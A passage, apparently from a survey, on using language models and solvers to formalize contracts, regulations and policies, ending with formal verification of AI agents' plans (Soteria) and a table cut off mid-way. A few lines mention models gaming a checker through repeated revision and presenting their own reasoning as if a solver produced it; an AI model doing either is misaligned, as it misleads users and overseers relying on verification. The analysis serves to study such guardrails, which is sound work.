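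The complaint rules could leave most of this out, because only suppliers close complaints. In a sale, each side may owe the other money, and the formal version has to represent the two debts separately.

### A short sale in Symboleo

Symboleo is a contract language that researchers at the University of Ottawa built around these concepts. Parvizimosaed, Sharifi and colleagues, in *Subcontracting, Assignment, and Substitution for Legal Contracts in Symboleo*, give a small example. A seller must deliver goods by one date, the buyer must pay by another, and the seller may terminate the contract if the buyer misses the payment date. In the notation of the group's fuller account, *Specification and Analysis of Legal Contracts with Symboleo*, these clauses come to:

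```
deliver:  O(seller, buyer, true,
            happensBefore(goodsArrive, deliveryDate));
pay:      O(buyer, seller, true,
            happensBefore(priceArrives, paymentDate));
cancel:   violates(pay.instance) →
            P(seller, buyer, true, terminates(self));
```

An obligation's first argument is the debtor and its second is the creditor, while a power's first argument is its holder. The third argument is a condition that must hold before the obligation or power takes effect, and "true" means there is no such condition. The fourth is what the debtor must bring about or what the holder may bring about. The trigger, written before the arrow, is the event that creates the power.

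If the buyer does not pay by the payment date, the seller gains the power to terminate the contract, but the contract continues until the seller uses that power. Termination ends every duty still active, including delivery. A program that terminated the contract automatically would misapply the clause, and a seller willing to wait two more days for the money would lose the sale.

Triggers and conditions are easy to confuse. In a variant of the group's main example, a meat sale, the seller must fill every order up to a total of 100,000 kilograms. Each order triggers a new delivery duty, on the condition that the total stays below the limit. If the total were the trigger, it would be unclear whether two orders create two duties.

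Symboleo also separates performing a duty from being liable for it. If the seller hires a carrier, the carrier becomes a performer of the delivery duty, but the seller stays liable to the buyer. A carrier's breach does not put the seller in breach, because the seller can still find another carrier before the due date.

Two tools check the finished specification, one by running test cases and the other by using a model checker. Parvizimosaed and colleagues intend lawyers and modellers to write specifications together, with the lawyers deciding what ambiguous terms mean.

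### The Ottawa experiments

In *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts*, Zitouni, Anda and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4o could translate contracts into Symboleo. They gave it a four-clause contract for the sale of a computer and tried 38 prompts. The prompts varied in whether they included Symboleo's grammar and explanations of its concepts, and in how many translated contracts they gave as examples, from none to three. Some also told the model that the user's "dream career" depended on the result.

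The researchers checked the output by hand for 16 types of error. Serious errors, such as a missing condition, counted 4 points. Medium ones, such as wrong logic, counted 3, and minor ones, such as a missing keyword, counted 2. The table shows the range of total error points, so lower is better.

| Examples in the prompt | No grammar or explanations | Grammar | Grammar and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
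| None | 177 | 149–162 | 171–199 |
| Vaccine supply contract, with or without an energy contract | not tested | 8–27 | 10–17 |
| Any set that includes the meat sale | 64 | 35–51 | 29–45 |

Examples helped far more than anything else, but adding the meat sale example made the results worse. It contained no environment variables, which stand for values known only while the contract is running, such as the amount a customer pays. GPT-4o then left these variables out too, even when the other examples included them. One complete example in a prompt apparently works better than three if some of the three are incomplete.

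Repeating the same prompt changed the score by up to 8 points, so the smaller differences mean little. The plea about the dream career did not clearly help. Zitouni and colleagues say that the grammar alone increased errors, but the score they cite, 199, comes from a prompt that also included the explanations. With only the grammar, the score fell from 177 to 149.

Three problems accounted for 49% of the errors: breaking the grammar, mishandling environment variables, and faulty syntax. One grammar error shows that the model had not grasped what a power is. The contract lets the customer take 5% off the price if delivery is late:

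```
Wrong:  P(customer, store, true, Happens(priceReduced)
          and Happens(paidAfterReduction))
Right:  P(customer, store, true,
          Triggered(obligations.oReducePrice))
```

A power changes what the parties owe each other, so the correct translation creates a new obligation with the lower price, while the incorrect one lists events that should follow from that obligation.

The scores are a poor guide to whether a specification would treat the parties correctly. The scoring deducts 3 points for wrong logic and 4 for leaving out all of an item's attributes, although wrong logic is more likely to go unnoticed. All the scores come from one short contract. Four other models scored higher than GPT-4o on both of the prompts they were tried with, though two of them led by no more than 5 points on the fullest prompt.

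Published tests of newer models on Symboleo are hard to find. These models would probably do much better if an editor reported the grammar and syntax errors in their output back to them.

### Templates and smart contracts

Another way to limit errors is to translate a template by hand and restrict what people can change in it. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (Meloche, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, built without a language model. Its users refine a template in a controlled language, a limited set of English phrases with fixed translations. In an energy contract, the template might only require a producer to dispatch power to the buyer. The user can add "before March 31, 2024" or "within 2 weeks of Buyer paying Prosumer", and the system updates the Symboleo version.

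A second tool converts Symboleo into a smart contract, a program that monitors a legal contract and may carry out parts of it. The tool generates JavaScript for Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform. About 41 lines of Symboleo became 618 lines of JavaScript, plus a shared library of some 3,000 lines. The refinements changed between 2% and 8% of the JavaScript across several files, and making these changes by hand would be tedious.

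Fixed translations do not guarantee a sensible contract. Suppose one user requires the power to be delivered within two weeks of payment, and another requires payment within two weeks of delivery. Both sides could then wait forever without breaching the contract. Meloche and colleagues tried each of these refinements, but not together. Symboleo's model checker could find the problem if someone thought to check whether delivery always happens eventually.

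Such a check is not possible without a formal specification. In *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models*, Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write smart contracts directly from five legal contracts. With help from two lawyers, the researchers listed the sequences of events that each contract provides for, then measured how many of them the code reproduced and how much it added. All the programs were syntactically correct, but they varied greatly in how well they followed the contract. The researchers consider them suitable as starter code under strict review. *SmartEval* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, attributes differences between models' and experts' programs partly to models following the specification literally where experts make design judgments.

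### Translating once and running many times

The best recent evidence comes from a company that sells contract automation. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate four commercial agreements into a formal language with conditions, price brackets, formulas and sequences of steps. For each transaction, a small model, GPT-5 mini, picked the relevant clauses and facts, and an ordinary program calculated the result. They compared this method with larger models that reread the whole contract for every transaction.

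On 400 simulated transactions, the translated contracts gave the right result 99.5% of the time. Models that read the text directly scored between 58% (GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning) and 83% (GPT-5.2 with it). Most of the gap came from a transport agreement with 76 branches and price brackets, on which the translation scored 98% and the best direct reader 46%. The direct readers mainly used the wrong inputs, for example by applying one tier's rate to a shipment in another tier, and almost never made arithmetic mistakes.

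In the company's process, legal engineers check the rules against the contract before anyone uses them, so the 99.5% probably does not describe the model's first attempt. The transactions also left out rare problems, such as malformed data, and the language cannot handle terms like "reasonable care". Still, the result is a good argument for translating contracts that consist largely of prices and dates. Both errors on the transport agreement came from GPT-5 mini, which picked the wrong clause in one case and left out some of the facts in the other.

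### Assumptions that the contract leaves out

The advantage of a solver is much less clear for confidentiality agreements, which contain little arithmetic. Wang and colleagues used ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from 607 real agreements. Each item pairs a clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the clause entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

The original labels reflected how people would read the contract. The researchers relabelled 400 items by a stricter test, under which a clause entails a statement only if the statement must be true whenever the clause is. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. They then added variants of some statements, bringing the total to 610 items.

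The table shows accuracy in percent. In the third method, the model translated the text into logic and then stated what a solver would conclude, without running one. In the fourth, the solver Z3 ran on the translation. Answering "neutral" every time would score 48%.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, with the instructions for formal reasoning | Formal reasoning by the model | Translation and solver |
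| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Only Claude did better with the solver than with a direct answer. Unusable code explains part of the solver's low scores, since DeepSeek could not repair 23.6% of its programs and Qwen could not repair 15.6%. Claude's score of 74.5% with the solver is also uncertain, because it implies that 25.5% of the answers were wrong, but the errors the paper lists by type add up to only 12%. If the list is right, using the solver was more accurate than Claude's own reasoning about the formulas.

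The two approaches tend to fail in opposite directions. Models that answered directly often found an entailment where the strict label was neutral, while the solver more often returned "neutral" where the clause did entail the statement. One clause covers all information disclosed, "regardless of the way or form". Does it cover information that one party passes on by speaking? In simplified form, the solver receives:

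```
Clause:      disclosed(x) → confidential(x)
Statement:   spoken(x) → confidential(x)
```

It can make the clause true and the statement false by treating some spoken information as not disclosed, so the result is neutral. The entailment holds once someone adds the missing assumption:

```
Assumption:  spoken(x) → disclosed(x)
```

Most lawyers would readily accept this assumption, but others need more thought. Another clause lets the recipient use information solely for "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This does not entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the parties may have agreed on the purpose in an email. The people who labelled the data disagreed on 19% of items, mostly about whether a clause contained enough information to entail the statement.

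Wang and colleagues propose using a solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would change a neutral answer, so that a lawyer can accept or reject them. They have not tested this, but it would put a short question to the right person. If the language model reasons about its own formulas instead, the lawyer does not see that question. In at least 15% of cases, every model reported a result such as "entailment" when the solver returned "neutral" for the same translation. A user who sees formulas next to the answer could easily believe that a solver had produced it.

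### Finding clauses that conflict

Solvers are more immediately useful for finding clauses that conflict. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues, 2025) describes ContractCheck, a tool for checking agreements to buy companies. In the paper's example, Eva sells a pretzel bakery to Chris. One clause requires Eva to transfer the shares, which only their owner can do, but another records that a bank owns them as security for a loan. The solver finds that these conditions contradict each other. The parties can still perform the contract as a whole, because Chris can withdraw if Eva fails to deliver. ContractCheck therefore checks each duty separately as well as the whole contract.

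A second conflict involves dates. The sale closes on day 28, and all warranty claims expire on day 70. Chris may report a defect up to 14 days after closing, Eva then has 28 days to fix it, and compensation is due 14 days after that. The solver returns a case in which Chris reports the defect on day 29. Eva has until day 57 to fix it, and compensation is due on day 71, one day after the claim expires. Different people could each draft a sensible deadline without noticing that the deadlines conflict.

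Khoja and colleagues translated the contracts by hand into prepared text blocks with a fixed formal meaning. *Delta1 with LLM* (2026) automates more of the work. A language model extracts statements such as "if exclusivity, then timely delivery" from a draft, a prover derives contradictions, and the model explains them and suggests changes. A contradiction may be an extraction error rather than a flaw in the draft, so someone has to reread the clauses before changing them.

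### Where translation errors are tolerable

Translation errors do little harm in drafting review because of that rereading. A false conflict wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time, and a missed one leaves the contract no worse than it was, provided that the lawyer still reads it as carefully as before. Errors also do fairly little harm in research simulations. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiate contracts, and Gemini then translates them, including remedies such as deducting a shortfall from the next payment. A mistranslation there distorts an estimate of what the contract is worth, but nobody loses money.

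Monitoring a live contract requires more accuracy. A false alarm about a late delivery is harmless if an employee checks it first, but if a late delivery goes undetected, the buyer can lose the chance to cancel in time.

Mistakes are hardest to correct when a contract executes automatically, because money moves before anyone checks the result. On a blockchain, the parties may also be unable to edit the program afterwards. As with the tax program, a misread clause produces the same error every time. Sójka and Kowalczyk recommend human review before high-value contracts go live. Their system handles about 1,000 billing events a month under more than 150 agreements, so a misread fuel surcharge could make up to 80 bills a year wrong for an average agreement. Running the new rules on last year's invoices would reveal such an error before the first payment, as long as the old invoices were right.

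## Checking compliance with translated regulations

A compliance check compares facts with rules, so both must be translated into logic. The regulation or policy needs translating once, while new facts, such as a customer's question or a student's record, need translating for each check. Suppose an airline offers a refund when a flight leaves at least five hours late. If the formal rule requires a delay of more than five hours, a passenger whose flight left exactly five hours late is wrongly refused a refund. The same happens if the rule is right but a model translates "we took off at seven instead of two" as a four-hour delay. In both cases, the solver reasons correctly from a mistranslation and reaches the wrong result.

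The second translation is harder to test in advance, because it happens thousands of times on text that nobody has seen before.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how the service works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A program first splits the policy into passages. For each passage, a language model finds the statements it can formalize and writes variables and rules in SMT-LIB. If the result contains a syntax error, the model receives the error message and tries again.

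Different passages often produce different names for the same concept, so the service compares the meanings of the variables numerically, merges those that are close, and renames any that share a name but not a meaning. This addresses the problem that Horner's group had with inconsistent atoms, but it could also merge names such as resolvable15Days and cannotResolveIn15Days, which are close in topic but opposite in meaning. Merging them would reverse a rule. An and colleagues give no error rate for this step.

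An expert can then review the rules, although the service does not require it. A checking tool lists unused variables and contradictory rules. Fixed templates turn the rules into structured English for the expert to read, so no language model can introduce errors at that step. A solver also generates test cases and the results the rules imply, and an expert who disagrees with a result has found an error in the rules. Reading everything is unrealistic for long documents, since a 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

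When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (the claim to check). Each model works from the original words, unlike the later steps of a roundtrip check. A solver then compares the translations. The confidence score is the share of translations that imply "if these premises, then this conclusion" without contradicting the premises. By default, all three must agree.

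This redundancy guards only against errors in translating the answer. All three models use the same variables, and the solver checks their output against the same rules. The variables' descriptions are especially important. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, an employee mentions two years of service, but the policy measures service in months. If the variable's description is just "How long the employee has worked", the models may not convert the years to months.

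The table shows the main verdicts, with examples based on a park's admission policy. The park gives visitors over 65 a discount and sells credits in batches of five.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and premises | "I am 70, so I qualify for a discount." |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the conclusion | "I am 70, so I do not qualify for a discount." |
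| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false | "I am 70, so $35.40 is not enough." |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | "I have just bought seven credits." |
| Ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree | "My grandmother gets a discount", if only some models assume that she is over 65 |

The service can also report that it found no translation or that the input was too complex. A "valid" verdict covers only what the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the claim may come out as valid. The service will probably list the note as untranslated, but the customer's own software has to check that list. The customer's software also has to do any blocking, because the service only returns findings,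 according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*

### The park example

The park policy comes from An and colleagues. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission with credits, which cost $0.60 each and are worth $1. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers no.

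| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $9 for credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits but has 6 cents left over with them, so the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the policy. The solver returns "satisfiable", with one case where the visitor gets in and one where they don't. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both classified the chatbot's answer as valid. They treated credits as a bad deal because the discount was smaller, without calculating the price.

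The verdict also depends on which interpretation of the policy the formal rules encode. If the tax applied to the $38.125 fee instead of what the visitor spends, the visit with credits would cost $35.94, and the chatbot would be right unless seniors can decline the discount. For a visitor with credits, the discount saves $9.375 and costs $10, so a senior who declined it would pay $34.65, or $35.25 with the tax on the full fee, and both amounts are within the budget. The policy doesn't specify what the tax applies to or whether seniors can decline the discount, so the solver relies on whatever the translation assumed.

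### What 99% soundness measures

An and colleagues report that the service exceeds 99% soundness. They tested it on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents. Of these, 377 answers were correct. The other 186 were not, mostly because the researchers had altered a correct answer, for example by removing a condition or turning a yes into a no. They ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, 1,131 of them on correct answers. They define soundness by the number of wrong approvals among all decisions:

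soundness = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

recall = 169/1,131 = 14.9%

Recall, the share of correct answers that the service approved, was about 15%. A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention, so they also report recall.

The table compares the service with some of the alternatives they tested. Precision is the share of approvals that were right, and accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. The last two rows follow from the makeup of the test set.

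| Method | Right approvals (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Soundness | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% | 42.4% |
| Amazon, single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% | 50.2% |
| Three model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 92.4% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
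| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | none | 33.0% |
| Approve everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0% | 100% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

The three translations prevented 17 wrong approvals but also 148 right ones. The model judges read the policy and the answer without translating either, and their approvals were nearly as reliable as Amazon's. Claude with extended thinking approved more than three times as many correct answers, and its precision was less than two points lower.

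Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, so high soundness does not guarantee a low false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the checker approves. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, a checker that approved everything would reach 99% soundness with a false positive rate of 100%. In the first version of the paper, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) are therefore wrong to write that soundness above 99% indicates a near-zero false positive rate. The service's actual false positive rate, 1.8%, is low and is a better figure to quote.

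The advertising is more misleading than the paper. An and colleagues measured an accuracy, in the usual sense of the word, of 42.4%. AWS announced the service's general release in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), and still promises "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong approval costs compared with an unnecessary referral to a person. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the error rates in the table still hold. The service would approve about 140 correct answers and one wrong one, while Claude with extended thinking would approve about 520 correct answers and four wrong ones. The service would therefore avoid three or four wrong approvals but make about 380 extra referrals. That is worthwhile if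 a wrong approval costs more than about 110 times as much as a referral, which might be true of a false promise of an interest-free loan but probably not of a wrong answer about a parking fee. The company also needs staff to handle the referrals.

Some rejected answers can go back to the chatbot for revision first. An and colleagues had a language model revise rejected answers using the solver's feedback on policies from six businesses, and the share of answers that the service judged valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Most of the gain came from answers that had been "satisfiable", because the solver's two cases show which condition is missing. Repeated revision could also lead a model to produce bad answers that pass the check, but there is some evidence against this. On 14 questions that the source documents could not answer, the service approved one answer after up to ten rounds,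 while four other checking methods each approved between nine and 14.

Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. A customer may accept that wait, but it would add up for an agent that needs a check before every tool call.

### Ambiguity in a refund policy

No expert had vetted the rules behind the 99.4%. An and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy with and without vetting and ran 62 tests on each version. Vetting raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none, but it took several hours. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people who did the vetting, so the improvement may be smaller on other questions.

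An and colleagues concluded that people should resolve the policy's ambiguities. The policy offers a refund after a death before the day of travel, but it's unclear whether a death on the day itself qualifies. It also offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours, without specifying whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it. Whoever vets the rules has to choose an interpretation, which the service will then enforce on every answer, even though a passenger who reads the published policy could reasonably disagree with it.

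Exceptions in distant parts of the document caused another problem. Near the beginning, the policy refuses refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. Much later, it lists exceptions, including for passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. The translation kept these as two unconnected rules:

```
flightOperated ∧ ¬travelled → ¬refund
deniedBoarding → refund
```

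When a chatbot correctly told such a passenger to expect a refund, the service returned "impossible", because no passenger can satisfy both rules. The result did show which two rules conflicted, but SMT-LIB cannot rank one rule above another, so the expert has to write the exception into the first rule.

In *VERAFI*, AWS researchers Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) also used the translated rules as instructions, putting them in the prompt of an agent that answers financial questions. This raised the share of factually correct answers by 4.3 percentage points to 94.7%. But no solver checks the answers, so the agent can misapply a translated rule just as it could the English original.

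### University policies as constraints on data

Many organizations already hold the relevant facts in a database, so there is no need to translate them from conversation. PolicyKG, built by Kaewsawee and two colleagues, translates policies into SHACL, a language for checking data. The researchers applied it to 81 pages of policies from the Asian Institute of Technology, a university in Thailand, and obtained 443 rules. A small language model, Mistral 7B, writes a formula with a deontic operator, and a fixed program converts the formula into a constraint. An obligation becomes a property that each record must have at least once, and a prohibition becomes a property that no record may have. A permission produces only an informational note.

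Translating a norm with the wrong deontic operator can produce false reports of violations. For example, the policies allow students to live off campus from their second semester. If the model translates this permission as an obligation, as it often did with permissions, the system reports every student who lives in a dormitory after the first semester as violating the policies.

The researchers' own example of a successful translation loses a condition:

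```
Policy:   All students must pay tuition fees before each semester.
Formula:  Student(x) → O payFee(x)
SHACL:    each Student has at least one payFee
```

A student who paid once, in the first semester, satisfies this constraint for good, unless someone clears the payment records every semester.

The researchers also tested whether first-order deontic logic is expressive enough for such policies. First-order logic can make statements about all students or all fees. Higher-order logic can also make statements about all properties or all rules, but it is much harder to automate. A program searched the 443 rules for six kinds of higher-order pattern and found none. Kaewsawee then read the 92 rules that the model had failed to turn into a usable formula, and concluded that first-order logic could express all of them. If the 443 rules are treated as a random sample, the true rate of higher-order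 rules is below 0.67% with 95% confidence.

That bound assumes that the audit caught every higher-order rule. Nobody read the other 351 rules for this purpose, and a search for fixed patterns can miss unusual wording. The audit also does not address how to decide which rule prevails when one overrides another, which has caused most of the trouble with exceptions. For example, a rule that lets the registrar waive a prerequisite in cases of hardship can be written in first-order logic, but the logic does not determine whether the waiver or the prerequisite prevails. PolicyKG recorded 12 such overrides but does not reason with them. The result is good evidence that ordinary university policies do not need higher-order logic, but little evidence about whether they need defeasible logic.

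A fixed vocabulary also helped PolicyKG name properties correctly. On 15 rules from the European Union's data protection regulation, the system chose the exact property name from a standard vocabulary 11 times when given a fixed list of names, but only once without the list. Giving the model the ten most similar names for each rule worked almost as well, with nine correct.

The system missed nearly all permissions in leases because the drafters wrote "shall be entitled to" and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation. The researchers expect a new word list to fix this. But the list currently affects only property names, and the model chooses between obligation and permission two stages earlier.

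### Traffic rules as classes of vehicle

*Using LLMs to Develop Legal Rule Ontologies for Compliance Checking* (Sartor, Francesconi and Wyner) translates rules from the UK Highway Code into an ontology, a formal description of classes and their properties. For each rule, a language model defines one class of compliant vehicles and another of violating vehicles, and a reasoning program sorts vehicles into them. Automatic checks report syntax errors and structural mistakes to the model. In one run, the model left out the statement that no vehicle can be in both classes, and added it after the check failed.

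Sartor and colleagues say they mainly tested syntax and structure, and the ontologies they print show how much such tests can miss. Rule 172 requires drivers to give way when they emerge from a junction with broken white lines, whether or not there is also a "Give Way" sign. Gemini 2.5's version correctly mentions only the lines, while Mistral's also requires the sign. Yet Gemini, not Mistral, had trouble with the structural checks, because of how it named and arranged its classes.

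The printed version of Rule 171 has two errors of meaning. The rule applies to junctions with both a stop sign and a solid white line. It requires drivers to stop behind the line, then tells them to wait for a safe gap. Only the first instruction uses "MUST", which the Highway Code reserves for legal requirements, but the ontology treats a breach of either instruction as the same kind of violation.

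It also defines a violating vehicle as any vehicle that did not stop behind the line or did not wait for a gap, without requiring the vehicle to be at a junction. If a car's log records "did not stop behind the line" on a motorway, the reasoner classifies the car as violating Rule 171 and infers that it is at a stop sign. A test with an ordinary car on an open road would have exposed this error. Sartor and colleagues describe scenario tests of this kind and suggest expanding them.

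### Food assistance rules as program code

Mistakes in public benefits can leave people with less money for food. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments by Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute in translating the rules of SNAP, the US food assistance program. The experiments, published in March 2025, used GPT-4o, so the error rates are out of date, but the kinds of error are still instructive.

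In one experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory, it got none of the income and asset limits right. When a search program gave it passages from the official manuals, it got everything right except one category in each state. In Georgia, it was wrong about how long a household's approval lasts. The relevant passage was missing from the researchers' collection, and GPT-4o filled in a wrong value instead of leaving the field empty. When a source is missing, the model can therefore produce a false rule that looks the same as the correct ones.

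In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote programs to decide who in Georgia must register for work. With a short prompt, its program used an applicant's school status in a rule for 16- and 17-year-olds but never collected it, so the program crashed. A detailed prompt produced the best program, but it was only partly correct. A third method, which went from a summary to an outline to code, added errors at each step, although the researchers had expected it to reduce them. The outline exempted everyone who cares for another person, but the policy exempts only those who care for a child under six or an incapacitated person. The researchers had no test cases from policy experts, so they judged the programs by reading and running them.

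### When a fact is missing

Records are often incomplete, and the formal language largely determines how missing information is handled. Suppose a supplier has closed a complaint, none of the other three grounds applies, and the file contains nothing about consent. The table shows how each approach would handle this file.

| Approach | Effect of a missing fact | Result for the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
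| Amazon's checks | The solver considers both possibilities | "Satisfiable", with one lawful and one unlawful case |
| SHACL, with consent as a required property | Absence counts as failure | Violation |
| Traffic-style ontology | A vehicle or file joins a class only if the data prove that it belongs | Neither compliant nor violating |
| Program that never asks for the fact | The program stops | Error message |
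| Program with default values | The program assumes an answer | Depends on the default |

In SHACL, a missing record makes a person appear to have violated a duty but complied with a prohibition. For example, if nobody recorded that a student damaged a library book, the student's record passes the check.

Default values are the most dangerous option because, unlike a crash, they leave no sign that an input was missing. The detailed SNAP prompt called for them for every optional input. If the default for "cares for a child under six" is "no", a parent who skips the question has to register for work and may never learn why.

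Treating a missing record as a violation is reasonable when the organization under review is responsible for keeping it, as a supplier could be for proof of consent. It is unfair to a benefits applicant whose caseworker forgot to enter a child's age. In that case, the program should report the missing fact and ask for it before anyone decides the application.

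## Checking an agent's plan before it acts

An airline may be unable to restore a reservation that an AI agent has wrongly cancelled. If the agent writes down its plan first, a program can check the plan for broken rules before the agent cancels anything. This check needs formal versions of both the plan and the rules.

### Making a plan readable

A checker reads a plan as a set of states joined by transitions. A state is a point the agent can reach, such as "reservation found, age of booking unknown". A transition is a tool call or a decision that leads to the next state.

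If the agent writes its plan as program code, an ordinary program can extract the states without a language model translating anything. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this with a restricted form of Python. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its plan in a small, purpose-built language that spells out every state and transition. A plan in ordinary words is riskier because a language model has to build the formal version. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote formal planning problems with valid syntax 96.1% of the time but with the right meaning only 24.8% of the time.

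A counterexample is a path through the states that breaks a rule. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, describe one way to find it. The model checker gives a solver a formula of this form:

start(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬rule(s₀, …, sₖ)

If the formula is satisfiable, the solution is a run of k steps that violates the rule. If not, no run of that length violates it. For a plan without loops, finding no violation at any length up to the longest path proves that the plan follows the rule.

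### Cancelling a reservation

He and colleagues' system, Soteria, works through such a proof for a passenger who wants to cancel reservation RES123. The airline's policy includes these two rules:

1. Before cancelling, the agent must verify that the passenger has not flown any of the flights.
2. The agent may cancel only within 24 hours of the booking.

The language model proposes a plan, shown here in simplified notation:

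```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(id)       → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours_since(resv.booked)   → CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs ≤ 24                      → DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                        → NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel(id)                       → DONE
```

The condition after "if" is a guard, and the agent may take that transition only when the guard is true. This guard enforces the second rule, but the plan breaks the first because it never calls the tool that checks for flown flights.

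To find the error without running any tool, Soteria adds some bookkeeping that exists only for the proof: a step counter and a log of calls to each tool that a rule mentions. It then turns the first rule into a verification condition, a statement that must be true wherever the plan can end:

```
for every call c in the cancel log
  there is a call n in the no_flown log with
    n.step < c.step
    n.reservation = c.reservation
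    n.result = true
```

If the booking is recent, the plan ends at DONE with one entry in the cancel log and none in the no_flown log, so the condition is false. If the booking is older, the plan ends at NOT_PERMITTED with an empty cancel log, so the condition is true. Dafny, the program verifier that Soteria uses, rejects this plan because the condition must be true at both ends. Dafny treats the booking's age as an unknown number, so a single proof covers every possible booking.

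Soteria reports the failed rule to the language model, which then revises the plan. A correct revision sends LOOKUP to a new state:

```
CHECK_FLOWN:  ok = no_flown(id)
              if ok                            → CHECK_AGE
              otherwise                        → NOT_PERMITTED
```

It would not be enough to call the tool and ignore its answer, because the condition requires the result to be true.

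Dafny also checks that each tool call has acceptable inputs and that the plan cannot get stuck. If the guards were "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", for instance, the plan would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old because neither guard would apply.

### How well it works

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail service, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and terminals. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Using the same models, they compared Soteria with no guardrail, a language model that judges each action, and two monitors that check formal rules during execution.

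Conformance, the share of tasks without any violation, was 100% for Soteria with every model and at most 93% for the alternatives. Soteria's average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without a violation, so the table also shows how many tasks the alternatives completed with or without a violation. The table's figures are percentages averaged over the four models, using the best alternative for each model and column.

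| Tasks | Soteria, success | Best alternative, success | Best alternative, completed with or without violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 70 | 43 | 61 |
| Retail | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Toolathlon | 14 | 5 | 20 |

If violations don't matter, Soteria's advantage falls from 1.7 times to about 1.2 times, and on Toolathlon the alternatives complete more tasks than Soteria. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, so an agent that writes the correct file without reading it back has failed. Whether that should count as a failure depends on how much the user cares about the rule.

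The plan check also contributes less to the 100% than one might expect. He et al. tested Soteria on the airline tasks, adding its parts one at a time. In the third row of the table, they add sub-plans, ready-made procedures for common jobs such as cancelling or refunding.

| Version | Conformance, GPT-5.4-mini | Conformance, Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan without verification | 74% | 54% |
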